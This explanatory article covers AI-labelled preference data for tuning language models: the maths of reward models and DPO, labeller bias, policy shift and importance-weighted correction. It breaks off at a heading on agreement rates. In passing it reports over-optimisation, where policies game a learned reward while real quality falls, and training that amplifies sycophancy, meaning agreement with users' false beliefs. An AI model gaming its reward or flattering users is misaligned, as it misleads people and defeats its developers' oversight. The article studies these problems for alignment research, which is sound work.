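# AI-generated preference data for aligning language models and how it departs from human preferences

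## How language models produce preference data and what it is used for

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then tune it into a usable assistant, and much of that tuning uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. A large dataset holds several hundred thousand pairs.

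People supplied the labels at first, which is why the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since about 2022, developers have used other language models for a growing share of the work. Synthetic preference data consists of pairs for which a language model wrote the prompt, wrote the responses, chose the label, or did all three. A language model that chooses the label is an AI labeller, and "AI-labelled" describes such a pair when only the source of the label matters. Developers usually still want the tuned model to suit some group of people, the target population, so it matters how far the labeller's choices depart from that group's. This gap is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trains on and the data or judgments it has to serve.

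### One pair, from label to tuned model

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google, gives an example of an AI-labelled preference pair. The prompt is a Reddit post to summarise, written by someone who adopted kittens that had caught a parasite in the agency's foster home. The writer wants the adoption fee back, although the agency had disclaimed responsibility for vet bills. Summary 1 mentions the disclaimer, a diagnosis of Giardia two days later, and the question of how to recover the fee. Summary 2 is much shorter and mentions only the parasite and the question of whether the agency can reimburse the owner. The AI labeller, a version of Google's PaLM 2, picked summary 1 because it was more coherent and covered more.

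It also called summary 1 accurate, although Lee and colleagues treat the Giardia detail as invented. The training data includes none of this reasoning, only a triple of the post $x$, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$.

Training needs numbers, and the usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and sets the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ at

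$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose summary 1 scores 2 and summary 2 scores 1. The model then predicts that summary 1 wins about 73% of the time. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

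Nobody knows the true scores. Developers therefore fit a reward model $r_\phi$, usually a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number, and adjust its parameters $\phi$ until it predicts the labels well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big].$$

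Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $m$ is the winner's score minus the loser's, $r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$. With scores of 2 and 1, the kitten pair contributes a loss of 0.31. If the label were reversed, the same scores would give a loss of 1.31, and training would move the scores closer together and then reverse their order.

Next comes the model that the developer actually wants to improve, the policy $\pi_\theta$. It starts as a copy of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically one that has already learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Reinforcement learning then samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and makes high-scoring ones more likely:

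$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's (zero if they are identical), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

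Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. The best possible solution to the penalised objective has a known form, $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

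$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and would be far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference, so it cancels. Putting what is left into the reward-model loss yields

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\big],$$

where the ratio $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is how many times likelier the policy makes a response than the reference model does.

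Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is larger when the policy's current ranking contradicts the label. A mistaken label on a pair that the policy had ranked correctly therefore has a larger effect on the policy than a correct label it already agrees with.

None of these formulas has a term for who chose the label. A reward model trained on AI labels estimates the AI labeller's scores, and every later step maximises those scores.

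### Asking a language model for a label

The procedure that Lee and colleagues used is still a fair template. For a pair of summaries it runs as follows.

1. The prompt opens with instructions. A short version asks which summary is better. A detailed version defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as a handbook for human raters would. A few worked examples can follow.
2. Then come the post and the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2.
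3. Optionally, the prompt asks for an explanation first. The labeller writes a few sentences of reasoning, and the researchers append these to the original prompt.
4. The prompt stops at "Preferred Summary=", so that the natural next token is "1" or "2". (A token is the unit, a word or part of one, in which a language model reads and writes.) The researchers read off the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ of those two tokens and rescale them with a softmax: $p_1 = e^{\ell_1}/(e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2})$.
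5. They swap the two summaries, run the whole thing again, and average the two results.

The output is a soft label such as [0.8, 0.2], which records how strongly the labeller leaned as well as which way.

The swap matters because PaLM 2's choice often depended on the order of the summaries. The largest version picked the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, nearly always the first, while the smallest did so on 56%, nearly always the second. Averaging helps because a labeller that gives 0.9 to whichever summary comes first ends up at 0.5, which means no preference. But averaging doesn't fully remove the effect of the bias. If the bias adds a constant to the labeller's log-odds, the averaged label still favours the summary the labeller would prefer without the bias, but is closer to 0.5 than the unbiased label would be.

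A soft label needs a small change to the reward-model loss. With $p$ as the labeller's probability for $y_1$ and $\Delta = r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)$, the cross-entropy version is

$$-\big[\,p\log\sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big].$$

For a single pair, this loss is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. With a label of 0.8, that means a score gap of about 1.4, whereas with a hard label of 1 the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The reward model copies the labeller's confidence as well as its choices, so Lee and colleagues describe the step as a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's behaviour into another.

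The labeller's written reasoning can determine which summary it prefers. When the researchers sampled the explanation for the kitten pair with more randomness, the labeller wrote that summary 2 included the Giardia diagnosis, which is only in summary 1, and preferred summary 2.

Labelling methods have since become more varied. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues have an open model, Qwen-3-32B, judge each pair of responses 32 times in random order and keep the majority winner as a hard label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a large model to score each response separately, from 1 to 5, on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and derives the comparison from those scores. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert reports that developers now more commonly have the labeller explain its choice and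 then state it than read the choice from token probabilities.

### What developers do with the labels

AI-generated preference data was first used to train reward models. The AI labeller labels a fixed dataset once, so using even a very large model is practical. The reward model, which can be much smaller, then scores outputs throughout reinforcement learning.

DPO needs only preference pairs. UltraFeedback, which Lambert calls the first prominent synthetic preference dataset, did much to make DPO popular. In 2026, Banerjee and colleagues used models to generate all of their preference data. An 8-billion-parameter model plays the user, with a randomly drawn persona to vary the requests, and writes conversations of one to three turns. The same model then writes two answers to the last turn, and Qwen-3-32B labels which is better. This produces about 105,000 conversations for helpfulness and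 110,000 for summarisation. The policy first learns to imitate the preferred responses, then trains on the pairs with DPO.

AI labellers can also filter preference pairs. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) tell a model to make one response in each pair better or worse than the other, so they know in advance which one should win. An ordinary AI labeller can then be used as an optional check to discard pairs in which the rewrite failed.

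A language model can also score responses during reinforcement learning, without stored labels or a reward model. Lee and colleagues ask the model to score each response from 1 to 10, average the possible scores weighted by the model's probability for each, $s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$, and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) still uses comparisons. A model rates every pair within a group of newly generated responses from −2 to +2, in both orders, and each response's reward is its mean margin over the others. The model also sees human annotations of two reference responses to the same prompt, so people still contribute. In a newer variant, a model writes a rubric, or checklist, for each prompt and then grades responses against it.

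Language models are also used in much the same way to evaluate finished models, and in that role they are called LLM judges. Their judgments are usually reported as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's response beats another's. A win rate means little unless the judge is identified, because a policy that has learned an AI labeller's preferences may do well with a judge that shares them. Banerjee and colleagues at least use different models for labelling and judging.

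### Four places where a shift can enter

Shen and colleagues factor a preference dataset into its parts:

$$\Pr(x, y_1, y_2, l) = \Pr(x)\,\Pr(y_1\mid x)\,\Pr(y_2\mid x)\,\Pr{}^*(l\mid x, y_1, y_2),$$

with $l$ for the label and the star for human judgment. Prompt, responses and label can each be synthetic without the others being so, and each brings its own risk.

If a model writes the prompts, the dataset may include requests that real users seldom make and miss ones they make often, a mismatch called prompt shift. Prompting the model with different personas is meant to widen the coverage, but the model still generates the requests for each persona.

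Response shift occurs when the responses in the pairs differ from those the policy would write. In standard RLHF, people also compare model-written responses, but these come from the model under training. Whether shift occurs therefore depends on which model wrote the responses and under what instructions. Lambert's *Preference Data* gives the example of a request for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. One can prompt a model with and without the constraint, then label the compliant poem the winner. The label takes almost no effort and is almost certainly correct, but the losing poem was written for a different request. RMBoost also deliberately accepts some response shift in exchange for fewer wrong labels, and Shen and colleagues argue that this is worthwhile when the shift is small relative to the errors avoided.

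Label shift occurs when the labeller chooses differently from the target population. Its effect depends on whether the differences are random or systematic. Random noise is labelling error with no consistent direction, and it largely averages out with enough pairs. Systematic bias consistently favours one kind of response, such as long answers, and a model trained on more pairs learns that bias more thoroughly. The simplest measure of the difference between two labellers is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which they choose the same response, but it doesn't show whether their disagreements are random or systematic.

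Shen and colleagues put the damage in terms of weights. Training on AI labels is equivalent to training on human-labelled data in which each example counts in proportion to

$$\frac{\text{probability that the AI labeller gives this label}}{\text{probability that people give this label}}.$$

When people agree almost unanimously and the AI labeller disagrees with them, the denominator is close to zero and the weight becomes very large. However, the analysis assumes that the labeller's errors depend only on the true label. This assumption fits random label flips but not a bias toward longer responses, which depends on the responses themselves and would need a richer error model.

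The remaining shift arises with any labels, human or synthetic, because training itself causes it. The reward model learned from responses of the starting model. As the policy changes, it writes things unlike anything in that dataset, and the scores become guesses. This is policy shift. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state it precisely. Let $\pi^1$ be the starting policy and $\pi^i$ the policy after some updates. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the best reward-model parameters for responses from $\pi^1$, and $\theta^*$ the best for responses from $\pi^i$. Then

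$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*),$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}$ is the reward-model loss on the current policy's responses, and equality typically holds only at the first step. Unlimited labels on the old responses do not close the gap, since a reward model of finite size cannot match human judgment everywhere and spends its accuracy where its data lie. The visible symptom is over-optimisation: the reward keeps climbing while people see no improvement, or a decline.

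Developers can limit this in several ways. The penalty $\beta$ slows the drift. Labelling a fresh round of current responses resets it, and AI labels are cheap enough to make frequent rounds practical. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model throughout training, on responses the policy has just sampled. Scoring responses directly with a language model avoids an out-of-date reward model, which was one reason Lee and colleagues tried it, but any bias in the scoring model then affects the policy directly. Theory also supports collecting data nearer to the policy, which can reduce the coverage coefficient that *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses for the mismatch between labelled responses and the policy's own.

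DPO has a related problem, because its pairs stay fixed while the policy changes. Still, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that in some DPO runs, responses from another source worked better than the policy's own. It concludes that distribution shift is neither the only factor nor the main one; the diversity and quality of the responses also matter.

### Constitutional AI, and why the practice spread

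Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the earliest documented large-scale use, which aimed to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The researchers wrote 16 principles and showed a language model a conversation, two candidate replies labelled (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." The researchers used the model's probabilities for (A) and (B) as soft labels, which worked much better than hard ones. When the model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were mostly close to 0% or 100%, and the assistants trained on them gave extreme responses, so the researchers clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

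This gave Bai and colleagues 182,831 AI-labelled harmlessness comparisons, one per prompt, with 140,335 of the prompts written by a model. For helpfulness they kept 135,296 human comparisons, and they trained a single reward model on both sets. The model that generated the AI-labelled pairs was also the starting point for reinforcement learning, which they suspected would keep the responses close to the policy's own, at least early on. When trained for too long, the policy still over-optimised, responding harshly to harmful requests or padding its replies with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for."

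Anthropic intended some of this departure from human labels. Crowdworkers in its earlier project had rewarded evasive replies to awkward questions, and the company wanted a model that would engage and explain its refusals. Whether a mismatch between AI and human labels is an error therefore depends on whether the target is what the available raters chose or what the developer thinks they should have chosen. Anthropic was still using the approach in January 2026, when it announced a new constitution for its model Claude and wrote that Claude itself uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

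Other developers had plainer motives, cost above all. Lee and colleagues put an AI label at $0.06 at 2023 prices, for two passes over a long prompt with reasoning, against $0.67 for a human one. Since then Banerjee and colleagues have estimated about one cent per helpfulness pair and two per summarisation pair, including the writing of the text. Their human figure, $1.30, divides what an older project paid its crowdworkers by the number of samples, so it is a rough replication cost. Taken at face value, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or some 98,000 synthetic ones. (Policies tuned on human and AI labels also turned out to be about equally popular with human raters for summarisation and helpfulness in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, which removed an obvious objection.)

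AI labelling is also much faster than human labelling. Lambert describes how a company buys human comparisons. It finds a vendor, negotiates a contract, agrees on detailed instructions, and receives weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. A smaller deal costs around half a million dollars, and much of the early data is discarded. Work in high-demand areas, such as mathematics and code, must be booked weeks ahead. With an AI labeller, a company can change the instructions by editing the prompt and running the model again. Bai and colleagues had already listed this faster iteration among their aims.

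AI labellers are also consistent. Banerjee and colleagues had their labeller vote 32 times on each pair, and its votes matched its own majority 92% of the time on helpfulness and 88% on summarisation. This doesn't show that the labels are correct, because a labeller can repeat the same mistake. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic data is "low-noise and high-bias". This is a useful first guess, but human raters are biased too, including towards flattery and length.

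People are still paid to compare responses. According to Lambert, frontier laboratories regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic work finds synthetic data comparable. He adds that human effort now concentrates on tasks at the limit of what models can do and on establishing ground truth. Some pipelines send the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model. NVIDIA mixes human preferences from the vendor Scale AI with model feedback. There is also a market for evaluation. Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that Arena, a company built on people's side-by-side votes between models, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue in 2026, within about eight months of launching a testing service for businesses. Lee and colleagues themselves hold that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

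It is hard to say how much of this human data ends up in any leading model. As of 2026, no developer had released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how the data was collected, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest systems is unknown.

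## What theory predicts when the labeller's preferences differ from people's

Take a prompt and two responses, and let $p_{\text{hum}}$ be the probability that a randomly chosen member of the target population prefers the first response. Let $p_{\text{AI}}$ be the probability that the AI labeller picks it. The labeller's discrepancy on that pair is

$$\delta = p_{\text{AI}} - p_{\text{hum}}.$$

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes AI feedback as replacing one probability with the other. If 60% of people prefer the longer of two answers and the labeller picks it 75% of the time, $\delta$ is +0.15 when the longer answer is listed first. Each pair has its own $\delta$, and the effect on training depends mostly on whether these values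 follow a pattern.

### Noise costs data, bias changes the answer

With unlimited data, a flexible enough reward model reproduces the label frequencies. If the first response wins with frequency $p$, setting the Bradley-Terry probability equal to $p$ and solving for the score gap gives the log-odds:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out how a labeller's deviations change this frequency. They write about human raters whose judgment shifts under stress, but the algebra holds for any labeller. If a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from a source with discrepancy $\delta$, the average becomes $p_{\text{hum}} + f\delta$. Independent deviations that average zero add sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, but deviations that consistently go in one direction shift the average by $f\delta$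 however large the dataset is.

Random label flips are a slightly awkward case. Suppose each label has a probability $\varepsilon$ of coming out reversed. The observed frequency is then $(1-2\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon$, which is closer to one half than $p$ is. With 20% flips, a 60% preference looks like 56%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 0.405 to 0.241. The order of the two responses survives, but more data does not restore the size of the gap. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, repair this with a modified loss. Where $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss on a pair, they use

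$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

which equals the noise-free loss on average. For a simplified class of policies with $d$ parameters and $n$ pairs, they prove that the remaining error is at most of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$. Holding that bound steady takes about 1.6 times as many pairs at 10% flips, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. So noise really is a data cost, provided that the developer knows the flip rate or can estimate it. Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation.

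Nothing similar happens with systematic bias. Du and colleagues derive the displacement for a reward that is a weighted sum of features, such as length or politeness. Let $X$ be the difference in features between the two responses, $\theta_{\text{hum}}$ the weights that fit people's preferences and $\theta_{\text{AI}}$ the weights that fit the AI labels. Then

$$\theta_{\text{AI}} - \theta_{\text{hum}} = H^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta X],$$

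where $H$ measures how sharply the loss curves between the two solutions. The number of pairs appears nowhere in the formula. What matters is $\mathbb{E}[\delta X]$, the average product of discrepancy and feature difference. A labeller can be far off on individual pairs and do no harm if its errors have nothing to do with any feature, while a small lean towards length on every pair adds up. (The average also depends on which pairs get labelled, so selecting pairs can expose errors that used to cancel.)

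At the rates that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, $1,000 buys 769 human labels or about 98,000 AI labels. The standard error of a log-odds estimated from $n$ labels is roughly $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. If people prefer long answers 60% of the time and the labeller 75%, the human estimate has a standard error of 0.074 and the AI estimate one of 0.007, but the AI estimate is centred 0.69 above the right value. The AI labels would be the better purchase here only if the discrepancy were below about 1.8 percentage points. The threshold would be higher for a real reward model, which has to learn many features from the same few hundred human pairs and so has much more sampling error.

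### The length example, step by step

Suppose every pair contains one long and one short answer that are equally good in all other respects.

1. Turn the preference probabilities into odds. Human labels give $0.60/0.40 = 1.5$ and AI labels give $0.75/0.25 = 3$.
2. Take logarithms to get the fitted reward gaps, $\ln 1.5 = 0.405$ and $\ln 3 = 1.099$.
3. Tune the policy. The best solution to the penalised objective multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and normalises. Dividing the long answer's probability by the short answer's removes the normalising constant:

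$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{long})}{\pi^*(\text{short})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})}\; e^{(r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}})/\beta}.$$

4. Put in the numbers. The starting model writes both kinds equally often, so the first ratio on the right is 1. With $\beta = 0.25$ the exponent is four times the reward gap, which gives odds of $1.5^4 = 5.06$ under human labels and $3^4 = 81$ under AI labels.
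5. Turn the odds back into shares. The tuned policy writes long answers $5.06/6.06 = 83.5\%$ of the time under human labels and $81/82 = 98.8\%$ under AI labels.

Short answers fall to about one in six under human labels and one in 82 under AI labels. Even the human labels overshoot, since a 60% preference produced 83.5% long answers. The objective pays for whatever wins more often, and $\beta$ determines how far the policy goes after it:

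| Penalty $\beta$ | Long answers, human labels | Long answers, AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 90.0% |
| 0.25 | 83.5% | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | over 99.99% |

In the bottom row, the two policies look nearly identical, although their odds of writing a long answer differ by a factor of about 1,000. A developer who tuned a model that strongly could easily conclude that the two sets of labels were interchangeable.

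A smaller discrepancy can do more harm if the human and AI preference rates fall on opposite sides of one half. If 45% of people prefer the long answer and the labeller picks it 55% of the time, the same calculation at $\beta = 0.25$ gives 30.9% long answers under human labels and 69.1% under AI labels, so training on the AI labels moves the policy in the wrong direction. Random flips can't do this as long as fewer than half the labels flip. With people's 60% preference and 20% uncorrected flips, the policy gives the preferred answer 72.4% of the time, which is too low but still above half.

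The agreement rate does not reveal the problem either, because a labeller that exaggerates the majority's preference agrees with people more often than they agree with each other. If each label is an independent draw, two people agree on the original 60% pairs $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. The AI labeller picks the majority's choice 75% of the time, so it agrees with a person $0.6\times0.75 + 0.4\times0.25 = 55\%$ of the time.

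Adding a few human labels barely helps. Replacing 5% of the AI labels with human ones lowers the share of labels that favour the long answer from 75% to 74.25%, and the tuned policy's share of long answers from 98.8% to 98.6%. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that simply mixing the two kinds of label does not correct the bias. They instead use the human labels to estimate the bias and subtract it in a debiased loss.

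The labeller's consistency can also widen the gap. Suppose the 75% describes how the labeller's answers vary when it judges the same pair repeatedly. A developer who takes a majority vote over 32 judgments will then record "long" on nearly every pair, and the log-odds grow without limit as the recorded frequency approaches 100%. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein et al., 2024) points out that a preference of exactly 100% implies an infinite reward gap, so the optimal policy never produces the losing response, however large the finite penalty. The paper also shows that DPO can reach this extreme with ordinary data, because most pairs have only one label. In a simplified setting where each response appears in a single pair and has its own parameter, every optimal solution drives the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's to infinity.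 Some of these solutions put almost all the probability on responses that are not in the dataset.

This arithmetic assumes that the answers differ only in length, the data are unlimited, Bradley-Terry holds, and the optimiser reaches the exact optimum. Real training violates these assumptions, and runs usually stop before the optimum. The result also depends on the starting mix. A model that began with 20% long answers would end at 55.9% under human labels and 95.3% under AI labels. In real data, longer answers often contain more, so some of the labeller's preference for length may be a reasonable response to content.

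Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend the calculation to any trait of a response. Let $g(x,y)$ measure the trait, for example 1 if the response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 otherwise. In the notation used here, tuning changes its average by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big),$$

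where the covariance is over the starting model's own responses. For length under human labels the right-hand side is 0.335, which takes the share from 50% to 83.5% as before. A trait therefore spreads if it is more common among the responses with large reward weights $e^{r/\beta}$. It can spread even if the labeller is indifferent to it, so long as it tends to accompany something that the labeller prefers. A starting model that always or never shows the trait leaves nothing to amplify. The direction can also reverse as the penalty weakens, because a handful of extremely high-scoring responses comes to dominate the covariance. This makes it risky to extrapolate from a lightly tuned model to a heavily tuned one.

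### When the policy leaves the labelled responses

The calculations so far assume that the reward model reproduces the labeller's preferences perfectly. Policy shift violates that assumption and causes over-optimisation even when every label comes from the target population.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated the effect in 2023 by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people and training smaller reward models to imitate it. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, optimising against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the gold score. The learned reward kept rising after the gold score began to fall.

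There are two explanations for the growing error, and they suggest different remedies. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes it to uncertainty. The data provide little information about unusual responses, so the reward model's scores for them may be badly wrong. More varied data would help. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the error instead to the reward model's limited capacity, which more data from the starting model cannot fix. They also show that maximising the reward fitted to the old responses generally leads to a different policy from maximising the one fitted to the new responses, even with unlimited pairs and training.

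Reward models lose accuracy on data from sources they weren't trained on. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared explicit reward models with the reward implied by a DPO-tuned policy. On test data from the training source, the two were nearly tied, with the explicit models more accurate in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, both kinds got worse, but the explicit model was more accurate more than 90% of the time. In one controlled test, the prompts stayed the same and GPT-4 labelled responses from a different model, following the original dataset's protocol. DPO's implicit reward was again less accurate, so changing only the responses was enough to produce a gap in accuracy.

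New labels from the AI labeller can detect policy shift, but only human judgements can reveal labeller discrepancy. In the length example, the policy that writes 98.8% long answers matches the AI labeller's preferences exactly, so new AI labels would confirm it. If the problem is over-optimisation, the AI labeller should judge the new responses to be poor even though the reward model scores them highly.

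### Correcting the reward model with importance weights

Labelling the current policy's responses would bring the reward model up to date. Ackermann and colleagues try to get the same benefit from the old labels. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, gives each old pair more weight if the current policy would be likely to produce it. In general, an average over one distribution equals an average over another once each example carries the ratio of its two probabilities. For a preference pair this importance weight is

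$$w = \frac{P(x)\,\pi^i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)}{P(x)\,\pi^1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi^i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l\mid x)},$$

with $\pi^1$ the starting policy and $\pi^i$ the current one. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the winner and half as likely to write the loser, the pair counts 1.5 times. Multiplying each pair's reward-model loss by $w$ and retraining gives a reward model aimed at the current policy's responses.

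In theory this works, because the corrected model's excess loss is at most $W$ times a quantity that shrinks to zero as the number of pairs grows, where $W$ is the largest possible weight. But $W$ can be enormous. If the policy makes every token of two 100-token responses 10% more likely, the pair's weight is about 190 million, and a few such pairs would far outweigh the rest. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights in their language-model experiments by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They thus tested a far weaker correction than the formula gives, and flattening brings back some of the bias that the weights were supposed to remove.

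They made two more concessions to practicality. They retrain the reward model only after every 100,000 training samples, and at each retraining they also reset the reference point of the penalty to the latest policy, since the new reward model should be accurate around there. An 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people. It labelled about 278,000 pairs and then judged the finished policies against reference responses:

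| Starting model and task | DPO | Standard reinforcement learning | Correction, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, short chat | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

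The gains are large for summaries and modest for chat. The extra computing time is small, at 653 minutes against 549 for the smallest model. But it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the weights. In a separate comparison on summaries, standard training won 59.6% of the time, resetting the penalty's reference point while keeping the old reward model won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. Most of the improvement came from the reset. Each figure is from a single run, and repeated runs of the main experiment had standard deviations of about two to three points, so the full method's further gain of 4.2 points is encouraging but not conclusive.

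The method also requires the starting model's probability for every response in the data. This is not a problem if one known model generated all the responses, but many synthetic datasets pool responses from several models. That creates a mixture response shift, which needs a different treatment.

The more serious limit for AI-labelled data is that the correction changes only how much each pair counts and leaves the labels as they are. The preference probability $P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)$ is in both the numerator and the denominator of $w$, so it cancels, and a perfectly corrected reward model still estimates the AI labeller's preferences. Ackermann and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels and judged the results. The win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%, which shows a better fit to GPT-4.1 nano's judgments, but no people judged the policies.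 Correcting the labels as well would require multiplying $w$ by the probability that people give the label divided by the probability that the AI labeller does, and estimating that ratio requires human data.

### What the theory leaves out

The definition of $\delta$ describes the target population's preference with a single probability. A value of 60% could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent, or that 60% of people always want long answers and 40% always want short ones. Both populations produce the same labels on average, the same reward gap and the same policy, which gives long answers 83.5% of the time. In the divided population, the minority therefore gets answers it dislikes about five times out of six, even though the labeller's discrepancy is zero.

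Some disagreements don't fit a reward function of any kind. Suppose one third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B two times out of three, B beats C two times out of three, and C beats A two times out of three. Bradley-Terry would need each score to exceed the next by $\ln 2 = 0.69$ all the way round the circle, which is impossible. The best it can do is give all three the same score, and the disagreement disappears from the reward model. (One of the methods that Xia and colleagues propose works with preference probabilities directly and avoids the need for scores.)

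The choice of target population also matters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research by Santy and colleagues, which found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Labels from such a group would also differ from the preferences of a wider public. An AI labeller that differed from the raters might be closer to that public or further from it, and the formulas don't determine which.

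Theory also cannot supply the size of $\delta$. The length example uses invented figures, and so do Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who stress that nobody has measured the effect they describe in a real system. In their illustration, the preference shifts by only three points, from 50% to 53%. At $\beta = 0.25$, that would lead to a policy that produces the favoured kind of response 61.8% of the time, so even small discrepancies are worth measuring. This is at least straightforward to do for AI labellers, because a researcher can ask the model about pairs that people have already judged.

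## Comparisons of AI and human judgments on the same responses

### Agreement rates

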